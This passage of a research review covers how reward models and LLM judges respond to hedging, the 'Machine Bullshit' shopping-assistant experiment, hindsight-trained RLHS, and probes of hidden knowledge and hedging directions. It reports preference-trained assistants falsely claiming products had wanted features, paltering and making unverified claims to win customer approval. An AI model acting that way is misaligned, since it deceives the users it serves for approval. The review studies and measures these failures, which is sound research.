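Developers also use language models in place of human raters, as Zhu and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to rank answers for their reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect such judges. In one part, GPT-4o added common hedges or strengtheners to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people checked the results. Five language models then marked each answer right or wrong. They were given a reference answer for comparison, so the wording should have made no difference.

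Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of correct GPT-4 answers in their plain form, 90.1% with strengtheners and only 47.8% with hedges. It also rejected 87.2% of wrong answers with hedges, compared with 46.8% without them, but only because it rejected hedged answers more often whether they were right or wrong. The larger Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8% of correct plain answers and 91.8% of hedged ones. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to wording. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound close to refusals, which may account for part of the effect.

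The paper also added hedges to a stronger model's answers and had the judges compare them with a weaker model's. More than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and did not penalise the hedges. Replacing human raters with language models could therefore add a bias against hedging that the humans would not have shown on the same task.

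### Reward models that favour doubt

OpenAI's explanation for InstructGPT's hedging requires a reward model with the opposite bias, one that scores hedged answers higher. These studies contain a few examples of reward models scoring expressions of doubt higher, but none matches that explanation well.

In the results of Fein and colleagues, the exception among the 20 combinations is a Llama-based reward model from AllenAI on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Even without correction, this reward model came close to rewarding hedges where it was itself mistaken. On questions where it picked the right answer, it scored the plain version of that answer higher 84.6% of the time. Where it picked a wrong answer, it scored the hedged version of the right answer higher 76.5% of the time.

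Leng and colleagues report a less selective case. When the prompt didn't explain the rating, StableLM 2 12B Chat favoured low confidence ratings on 59% of chosen answers and 61% of rejected ones. With the explanation, it favoured high ratings on both, so it may simply have misread the unexplained numbers.

The results suggest that a bias towards hedging is uncommon, but they don't rule one out in OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT, which was not tested and whose raters had unusual instructions. Fein and colleagues' tests of answer length suggest how such a bias could arise. DeBERTa favoured long answers, a well-known fault that developers of newer reward models tried to remove by curating their training data. Several of the newer models were then biased against long answers. AllenAI's model scored a concise right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but a wordy right answer only 56%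 of the time. Instructions to reward humility, meant to curb overconfidence, could similarly overshoot and produce a bias towards hedging.

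## The marketplace experiment: claims that stop following the model's own estimates

The studies of reward models show how training can favour a confident tone. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained shopping assistant's claims with its own estimate of the facts, which those studies don't do. After preference training, the assistant usually claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, even when its prompt listed the feature as absent.

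### The customer and the product list

The assistant works for an online shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The assistant's prompt lists eight features of each television, and the entry for resolution might be "8K", "4K" or "not specified". The customer can't see this list, so they have to ask the assistant about the resolution.

The trained models came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with two small models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Instead of human raters, they used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to play a customer visiting two shops. It read its conversations with both shops' assistants and chose the shop whose service it found "more satisfactory". The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training. In a check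 on ten scenarios, the larger model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time.

The simulated customer knew what it wanted but couldn't see the product list, so its choice couldn't depend directly on whether the assistant's claims were true. As in the earlier reward calculation for a rater who can't check answers, the best policy is to give whichever kind of answer pleases the customer more. A customer would probably like to hear that a cheap television has the resolution they want.

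*Machine Bullshit* used three versions of each of 1,200 test scenarios. The versions differed only in whether the wanted feature was present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product. Another language model then classified the assistant's claim about that feature. The table shows how Llama 3's claims changed with training.

| Entry in the product list | Claims it has the feature | Says it is uncertain | Claims it lacks the feature |
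|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The results for Llama 2 were similar. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% where the feature was not specified and from 18.8% to 70.9% where it was absent.

If the three cases are equally common, Llama 3's claims that a product had the feature were correct 73% of the time before training and 39% of the time afterwards, little better than the 33% chance that a random product had it. The model's claims that a product lacked the feature remained about as reliable as before, but it made them less than half as often.

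### Frankfurt's idea of indifference

The paper's title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only how it affects the listener. A shop assistant who always lied would claim a feature exactly when the product lacked it, but an indifferent one would claim it equally often whether or not the product had it.

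Researchers and philosophers disagree about how this idea applies to a language model. Liang and colleagues treat the model as an agent with an "effective belief" (how it represents the facts internally) and an "effective intent" (the outcomes it favours). DeVilling says the indifference lies in the reward instead. If approval doesn't depend on truth, training pushes the model towards approval whatever the facts are, and the result is "bullshit without bullshitter". A talk called *Output first* (2026) proposes a definition based entirely on the text a model produces, which would make it unnecessary to measure belief.

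The concept may also not correspond to a single behaviour in models. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions and told them to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. The models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly when told to be truthful, but each responded differently to the instruction to bullshit. These models were following a prompt, so the result doesn't show what indifference learned from a reward would look like.

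The marketplace reward fits DeVilling's description well, because the simulated customer had no way to check the claims. But this doesn't show that the trained model's claims are independent of its own estimates. To find out, the researchers needed to compare the two.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues asked the model, separately from the sales conversation, whether the product had the feature. The model could answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and the researchers took the probability it gave to "yes" as its estimate, p. The claim y is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it did not. The index is

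Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the point-biserial correlation, the usual correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable:

r = (average p where y = 1 − average p where y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates and q is the share of claims that are positive. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the estimates, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. The formula uses the absolute value of r because a consistent liar's claims also depend on the truth, but in reverse.

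Suppose the model's estimates for four products are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and it claims that the first two have the feature. The average estimate is 0.85 for the claimed products and 0.25 for the others. With σ = 0.304 and q = 0.5, r is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.304 × 0.5, or about 0.99, so the index is about 0.01. The table compares this result with other sets of claims about the same products.

| Claims, in order of the estimates | r | Index |
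|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.66 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the model makes one more positive claim, and the index rises from 0.01 to 0.34. But the claims still follow the order of the estimates. The model could have produced the first row by claiming the feature wherever it considered it at least 50% likely, and the second by lowering this threshold to 25%. A lower threshold alone can therefore raise the index, without any indifference to the estimates. The last row has the same index as the second, even though the model denies the feature only for the product it is surest has it. If the model claims the feature for all four products, the index is undefined.

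Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355) on the original test scenarios. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

### A lower threshold explains most of the change

The table of Llama 3's claims can be used to test how much indifference the result requires. As in the InstructGPT calculation, a fixed bonus for one kind of answer multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor everywhere. Before training, the odds of a positive claim were 7 to 1 where the feature was present, 0.26 to 1 where it was not specified and 0.13 to 1 where it was absent. Multiplying all three by 17 gives about the same total number of positive claims as the model made after training.

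| Entry in the product list | Positive claims before training | Predicted by a factor of 17 | Observed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Not specified | 21% | 82% | 85% |
| Absent | 12% | 69% | 68% |

The single factor predicts all three rates to within about three percentage points, and it would also produce a large rise in the index. If we assume the model's estimates are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three cases, the index rises from 0.37 to 0.67 with either the predicted or the observed rates. This 0.30 rise is close to the published 0.285, although that figure comes from a different mix of scenarios and from measured estimates.

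The fit isn't perfect, because Liang and colleagues found that training increased the odds of a positive claim significantly more where the feature was not specified than where it was absent. They also report that Cramér's V, a measure of association between the product list and the claims, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. But this measure shares the index's weakness of falling when nearly every answer becomes positive.

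An AUROC would distinguish the two explanations better. Here it would be the chance that the model's estimate is higher for a product it claims has the feature than for a product without that claim. It is 1 for both of the first two rows in the four-product example, because lowering the threshold doesn't change the order of the estimates. Researchers who probed models' hidden states have found more direct evidence of a shifted answer threshold.

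A lower threshold for claiming a feature doesn't excuse the assistant. It claimed the wanted feature for about two thirds of the products that its prompt listed as lacking it, which would mislead customers whatever the cause. The cause matters more for repairing the model. If the product list still influences the model's claims, developers may only need to change which claims they reward. If the list no longer has any influence, the model would have to learn again to base its claims on it.

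### More vague wording, fewer admissions of ignorance

Liang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini model label the replies for four kinds of misleading language. After training, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "might" or "many") rose by 26.8%, and unverified claims (assertions without evidence) rose by 55.6%. Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, and paltering (the use of true statements to mislead) rose by 57.8%.

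So hedging and unsupported assertion increased together. The assistant also became much less likely to admit that it didn't know. When the feature was not specified, the share of replies that expressed uncertainty about it fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Someone who only counted words like "might" could have concluded that the assistant had become more cautious.

In one of the paper's examples, both changes happen in the same reply. A customer asks which of three televisions has HDR, a display feature, but the list doesn't specify it for any of them. Before training, the assistant recommended one, said it wasn't certain that this television had HDR, and suggested checking the product page. After training, it said that two of the televisions "are likely to have HDR capability" and later that they might meet the requirement. "Likely" is a hedge, but nothing in the list supports it, so it makes a sale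 easier without showing the customer what the assistant knows.

The increases were smaller outside the marketplace. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants play 100 different roles, weasel words rose by about 9.9% and unverified claims by 9.4%. On questions about politics, the increases were 9.8% and 4.2%.

### Which statements harmed customers most

The researchers measured harm with a score for the customer's purchase, called utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and the second 0.77.

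They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the utility from the four labels:

utility = b₀ + b₁ × empty rhetoric + b₂ × weasel words + b₃ × paltering + b₄ × unverified claims + error.

Each label is either present or absent. Its coefficient estimates how much the utility differs between replies with and without it when the other three labels are the same.

| Label | Coefficient before training | Coefficient after training |
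|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. Afterwards, paltering was clearly the most harmful, lowering utility by an estimated 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Weasel words went from being slightly harmful to having no significant effect.

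The coefficients compare replies with each other, so they don't show that hedges had become harmless. The replies without weasel words had changed too, and if many of them are now false, a vague reply can look harmless by comparison.

The labels also overlap. In the paper's example of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained assistant says the cheapest vacuum "may meet your requirement" and praises its other features. It doesn't mention that this vacuum's filter type is unlisted, or that another vacuum, for $34 more, definitely has the right filter. The hedge "may" misleads the customer while keeping the recommendation literally true, yet the regression can count the harm under paltering.

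### How far to trust the measurements

People found the four kinds of language hard to recognise. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 participants judge replies to 30 BullshitEval scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority of participants in 70% to 90% of cases, but the majority view is a weak benchmark when individuals barely agree. In a second study, 89% to 96% of people's judgements agreed with the AI judge's, but these participants had first read its reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced them.

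The low agreement weakens the figures for weasel words and the harm regression. It matters less for the rise from 20.9% to 84.5%, because that figure depends on a simpler judgement about whether the assistant claimed a particular feature.

Each estimate of belief comes from the first token of a forced choice between yes and no, and reward training can distort such answer probabilities, as it did GPT-4's. The question also offers no way to answer that the list doesn't specify the feature, so it is unclear what p should be when the assistant ought to express doubt. The formula also requires reducing the three categories of claim to two. Suppose a model gives estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a present, unspecified and absent feature, and answers "yes", "I don't know" and "no". If "I don't know" counts as 0, the model's index is 0.13, even though it reported everything faithfully.

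Another way to measure a model's belief is to ask for it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate the probability that their answer is true and, separately, how well they could defend it. This distinguishes belief from commitment, but both ratings are stated confidence, which may not faithfully report what the model believes.

The index is particularly hard to interpret for larger models. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, which would suggest almost total indifference, but they used only scenarios with an unfavourable fact that the assistant ought to disclose. The index would be undefined for an assistant that disclosed every such fact, and an assistant whose estimates were all close to 1 could score near 1 just because those estimates barely varied. The correlations printed beside these values also don't fit the formula.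 A correlation of −0.48 gives an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952, so the printed correlation probably has its decimal point in the wrong place.

The experiment tested one kind of preference training on two small models. The reward was based only on satisfaction, whereas companies usually also ask raters to consider accuracy and harm. The paper calls the starting models base models, but their replies already read like a polite assistant's before this training, so they may have had earlier preference training. If so, the figures show what this reward added, not the effect of RLHF in general.

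Other studies suggest that the choice of reward makes a large difference. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) treats RLHF as likely to reduce deception in general, and uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce it. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning for honesty made models lie less often. Fine-tuning graded on deception made some lies more successful, but did not clearly change how often the models lied when they had an incentive to. The training runs were small, and the paper cautions that other methods might still increase lying. Neither study repeats the marketplace experiment.

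### Rating the assistant after the purchase

As a remedy, the researchers propose collecting ratings later. A customer who rates the assistant right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, removes that influence. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, without using the assistant's claims. The simulated customer says which shop was better only after seeing that outcome.

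With Llama 2 and PPO, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the researchers used the assistant's own small model to simulate the outcomes.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people in the United States. Participants chose products with help from one version and rated that version before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

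| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so training a reward model on them would have produced almost no preference for the more honest assistant. The ratings differed only once people knew what they had bought. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used assistant replies written in advance, but it shows that the problem occurs with real people as well as simulated customers.

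Training with hindsight can also restore appropriate expressions of doubt. In one example, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, and the list didn't specify whether the cheapest of the three could. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could. The one trained with hindsight said that the cheapest television's 3D capability was not specified and recommended the cheaper of the other two.

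But the assistant can still mislead customers about anything they never find out. In the main version of the method, customers learn only about the product they bought. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained assistant recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although the list included another suitable model for $770. The customer got the racks and had no reason to complain. Showing customers the features of all three products would reveal the cheaper option.

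The method also rewards good outcomes rather than faithful reports. In the shop, these largely coincide because the assistant gets its information from the product list, which also defines the truth. They can differ when a model answers from memory. Hindsight feedback would penalise a model that consistently and confidently dates Newcomen's engine to 1698, even though the answer faithfully reports what the model believes. Someone would also first have to supply the correct date, since a user who believes the answer may never see an outcome that reveals the mistake.

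## Hidden-state probes of knowledge and of hedging

The Bullshit Index treats a model's answer to a yes-or-no question as its belief, but reward training can distort such answers. A probe instead reads the hidden states that the model computes before it answers. Researchers using probes have found evidence of knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal, and of a part of the computation that makes the model hedge. But the output probabilities often contain much of the unrevealed knowledge too, and few studies have tested whether preference training keeps it out of the answers.

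### How researchers train and test a probe

To train a probe that recognises right answers, a researcher gives the model many questions, each followed by an answer, and records the hidden state h at the last token. She labels each answer right or wrong and fits a formula that predicts the label:

probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b).

As in the reward model calculations, σ turns any number into a probability. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. If hidden states had just two numbers and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the state (1.2, 0.4) would give 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which σ turns into 82%.

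A simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. The further a new hidden state lies along the resulting direction, the more it resembles those of right answers. Fein and colleagues used the same method for hedged and plain answers in reward models.

The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. If Newcomen's engine appears in both the training and test questions, the probe may have just learned the date. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and pick the best layer using a separate set of questions, since picking it on the test questions would inflate the result. They also need to check how well the text alone predicts whether an answer is right. If wrong answers tend to be shorter, a probe can do well just by detecting length.

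Even a probe that passes these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, hidden states might reveal how many words a question contains even if the word count doesn't affect the answer. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state and letting the model continue. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence it. But adding a large multiple may have effects that never occur when the model runs normally.

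### Knowledge that the answers don't express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models encode more facts than they express. They measured knowledge of a fact by whether right answers to a question score higher than wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

A K of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one. K is like AUROC, but the researchers calculate it separately for each question, so a scoring method can't raise it just by detecting which questions are easy.

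An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model chooses "correct" when asked to judge the answer. Their internal score came from a probe. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

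In one example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
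| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

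A model can have a perfect K without having grounds for certainty. The probe gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right, so a faithful report based on the probe would still contain a hedge. The faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues proposed also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. A plain "BMW" scores 0.76 if confidence is the model's answer probability and 0.02 if it is the probe's estimate.

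Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the samples didn't include it.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave when they sampled with more randomness. If they had used questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question rather than which answer was right. With invented wrong answers, it might have learned to detect probability instead of correctness, because the model would have assigned those answers a low probability.

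The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though that answer appeared in none of the 1,000 samples. A user would almost never see these answers. Using the probe to choose among the samples therefore raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%.

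Llama's gap was small because it was good at judging answers that it was unlikely to write. To write "Volvo Buses", a model has to favour those tokens over every other continuation, including "BMW", which often appears near "B58". When the prompt already contains the answer, the model only has to recognise it. Putting the answer in the prompt raised Gemma's probability for "Volvo Buses" from almost zero to 98%, though "BMW Group" scored just as high. Asking the model to judge an answer gave the best external score for all three models, and for Llama it recovered much of the knowledge missed by measuring how likely the model was to write the answer.

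Part of the remaining gap may arise because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the model judged answers without any examples. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, made a similarly uneven comparison on a different task. They predicted three labels describing what a user's request requires, such as outside information or an action like booking a flight. Probes trained on 1,600 requests got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests. The models did substantially worse when they classified the requests in words after seeing four examples.

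### One misplaced threshold

Sometimes a model's answers hide its knowledge simply because they are all the same. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained a single change that made them invalid. The model said YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

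A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on types of argument left out of the probe's training. But the logit for YES minus the logit for NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887 and no training. The model's output therefore already contained most of the information.

The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. If the margins were 3.5 and 3.2 for two valid conclusions and 2.6 and 2.4 for two invalid ones, the model would output YES for all four. A threshold of 3 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. In the experiment, every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

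The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the 30th, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This is about as well as any threshold could do, since an AUROC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of about 80% if the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 82%. The examples moved the average margin very close to zero and largely preserved the ranking of conclusions by margin.

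Villuri and colleagues then tested five models with three phrasings of the prompt, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, which made 120 set-ups. In the 90 set-ups with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less. The other 30 set-ups used arbitrary letters as labels, and there the explanation sometimes failed. In one of them, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No change of threshold can fix that.

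These 120 set-ups tested the threshold explanation, not how often a probe was needed. A smaller group of tests directly compared probes with margins. In the maze tests, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position.

| Model and task | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 0.980 | 0.989 |
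| Qwen3-0.6B, short mazes | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, long mazes | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The probe helped the smallest model most. For the larger models it added only about 0.01, but it still gave the right answer on 63% of the 82 logic problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong. Neither method found much on the long mazes, probably because the model hadn't worked out the position.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This fits their logic problems better than it fits *Inside-Out*. The knowledge measure in *Inside-Out*, K, depends only on the order of the scores, so moving a threshold can't change it. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to judge each answer, which measures something equivalent to a margin, and the probe still did better. The remaining gap may be larger in *Inside-Out* because the models had to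 recall obscure facts, whereas the logic problems supplied everything needed for the answer.

The logic study raises another problem for probes of longer answers. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROCs under strict marking were 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so many of the errors were visible without a probe.

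### A direction that controls hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for what determines how doubtful an answer sounds, whereas the studies above looked for knowledge of the right answer. They defined verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the decisiveness that Yona and colleagues used in their faithfulness score, and had a language model estimate it.

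They compared this with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To calculate it, they sampled several answers to a question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group).

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers date Newcomen's engine to 1712, and about 1.03 if five give 1712, three give 1698 and two give 1705. If a model's hedges were faithful, its verbal uncertainty would rise with this entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA.

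Ji and colleagues found the hedging direction by averaging the hidden states for the questions the model answered most doubtfully, then subtracting the average for the questions it answered most confidently. They took these states at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Adding the direction during generation made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. This worked in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, though the effect was weaker in Qwen. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. Steering shows that this direction can change the wording, whereas the *Inside-Out* probe shows only that information is present.

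The mismatch between semantic and verbal uncertainty also helps to detect hallucinations, defined here as wrong answers given instead of refusals. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine pairings of three models with three datasets. The AUROC rose by only 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA but by 0.22 for Qwen on PopQA. Part of the benefit comes from refusals, which have high verbal uncertainty and can't be hallucinations under the study's definition. Qwen refused 37% of the PopQA questions.

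The researchers then used the direction to reduce confident errors. When their detector flagged a likely hallucination, they pushed the hidden states towards hedging by an amount based on

semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

after scaling the semantic uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the three datasets before and after this change. Before it, almost all the wrong answers sounded confident.

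| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

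Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, relative to their original rate. In the smaller Llama model, about two thirds of the reduction came from giving fewer wrong answers, mostly by refusing more often, and only a third came from hedging answers that were still wrong. The correlation between the model's verbal and semantic uncertainty rose from 0.34 to 0.55, so its wording became more faithful by this measure.

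Some of the improvement had little to do with the hedging direction. Pushing the smaller Llama model in random directions instead produced more than two fifths of the reduction in confident errors. On TriviaQA, random pushes lowered the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the hedging direction lowered it to 19.0%. The hedging direction's advantage was much larger on NQ-Open, where random pushes lowered the rate from 40.2% to 35.2% and the hedging direction lowered it to 26.2%.

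The method also corrects only overconfidence. If an answer sounds more doubtful than the samples warrant, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero, so a needless hedge stays. Semantic entropy can also be misleading. If five answers all give 1712 but each adds a different detail, it may count them as five different meanings and treat a consistent model as unsure.

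### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, examined why a model may leave out a hedge when it has the evidence for one. They gave Qwen3-4B 450 short stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should reply that it might be. The evidence was inconclusive in 300 stories and settled the question in the other 150.

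When the evidence was inconclusive, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of its ordinary sentences. The figure was 27% when the prompt invited it to say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as certain. The model had to give this rating without writing an answer first, so the 80% figure may not apply to ratings that follow an answer.

To find the cause, they used transcoders, networks that approximate a layer's computation using many small features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and made either "is" or "might" more likely as the next word. A small group of features was responsible for most of the effect on "might". They found no such group for "is", which came from features active in both kinds of story.

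The researchers tested this by changing the features. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features cut the share of correctly hedged sentences from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features left the model just as certain. Boosting the uncertainty features to at least 2.5 times their normal strength corrected 32 of 34 sentences that had been wrongly certain. Tripling their strength also turned 30 of 82 wrong yes-or-no answers into "I don't know", but it lowered only one of 241 wrong ratings of 5.

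In this model, then, certainty is the default, and a hedge appears only if the uncertainty features are active enough to override it. A similar mechanism could explain why most of the false confidence in *Wrong with Confidence* came from plain statements rather than claims of certainty. But the study of these features covers one model, which answered without written reasoning, and the doubt came from gaps in a story. A model that hedges because its memory of a date is unreliable might use different features.

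### Whether preference training causes the gaps

The studies by Gekhman, Ji and Mazzaccara measured gaps in models that had already been through post-training, but not in the same models before it. Researchers would need to find that preference training widened the gap before they could blame it. Few studies compare models before and after preference training, and their results are mixed.

Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES to nearly everything. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and its AUROC was 0.91. The base version of Qwen3-4B had almost no such offset. They conclude that preference training did not create the misplaced threshold. Preference training may have made the threshold worse in the smaller model, where the offset was 4.6 after post-training, but the two versions used different prompt formats. When the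 researchers gave the post-trained small model the base model's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.60, so the offsets aren't directly comparable.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and finished models in more detail. They gave the base Llama 3.1 8B simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and found the direction in its hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They did the same for Meta's finished version and for a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

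The directions were very similar. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the finished model about as well as a probe trained on the finished model itself. Across six datasets, the base-model probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. The base model's direction was also about as effective at switching the finished model's verdict between TRUE and FALSE. This supports using the finished model's hidden states to measure what it favours, since post-training didn't destroy the signal.

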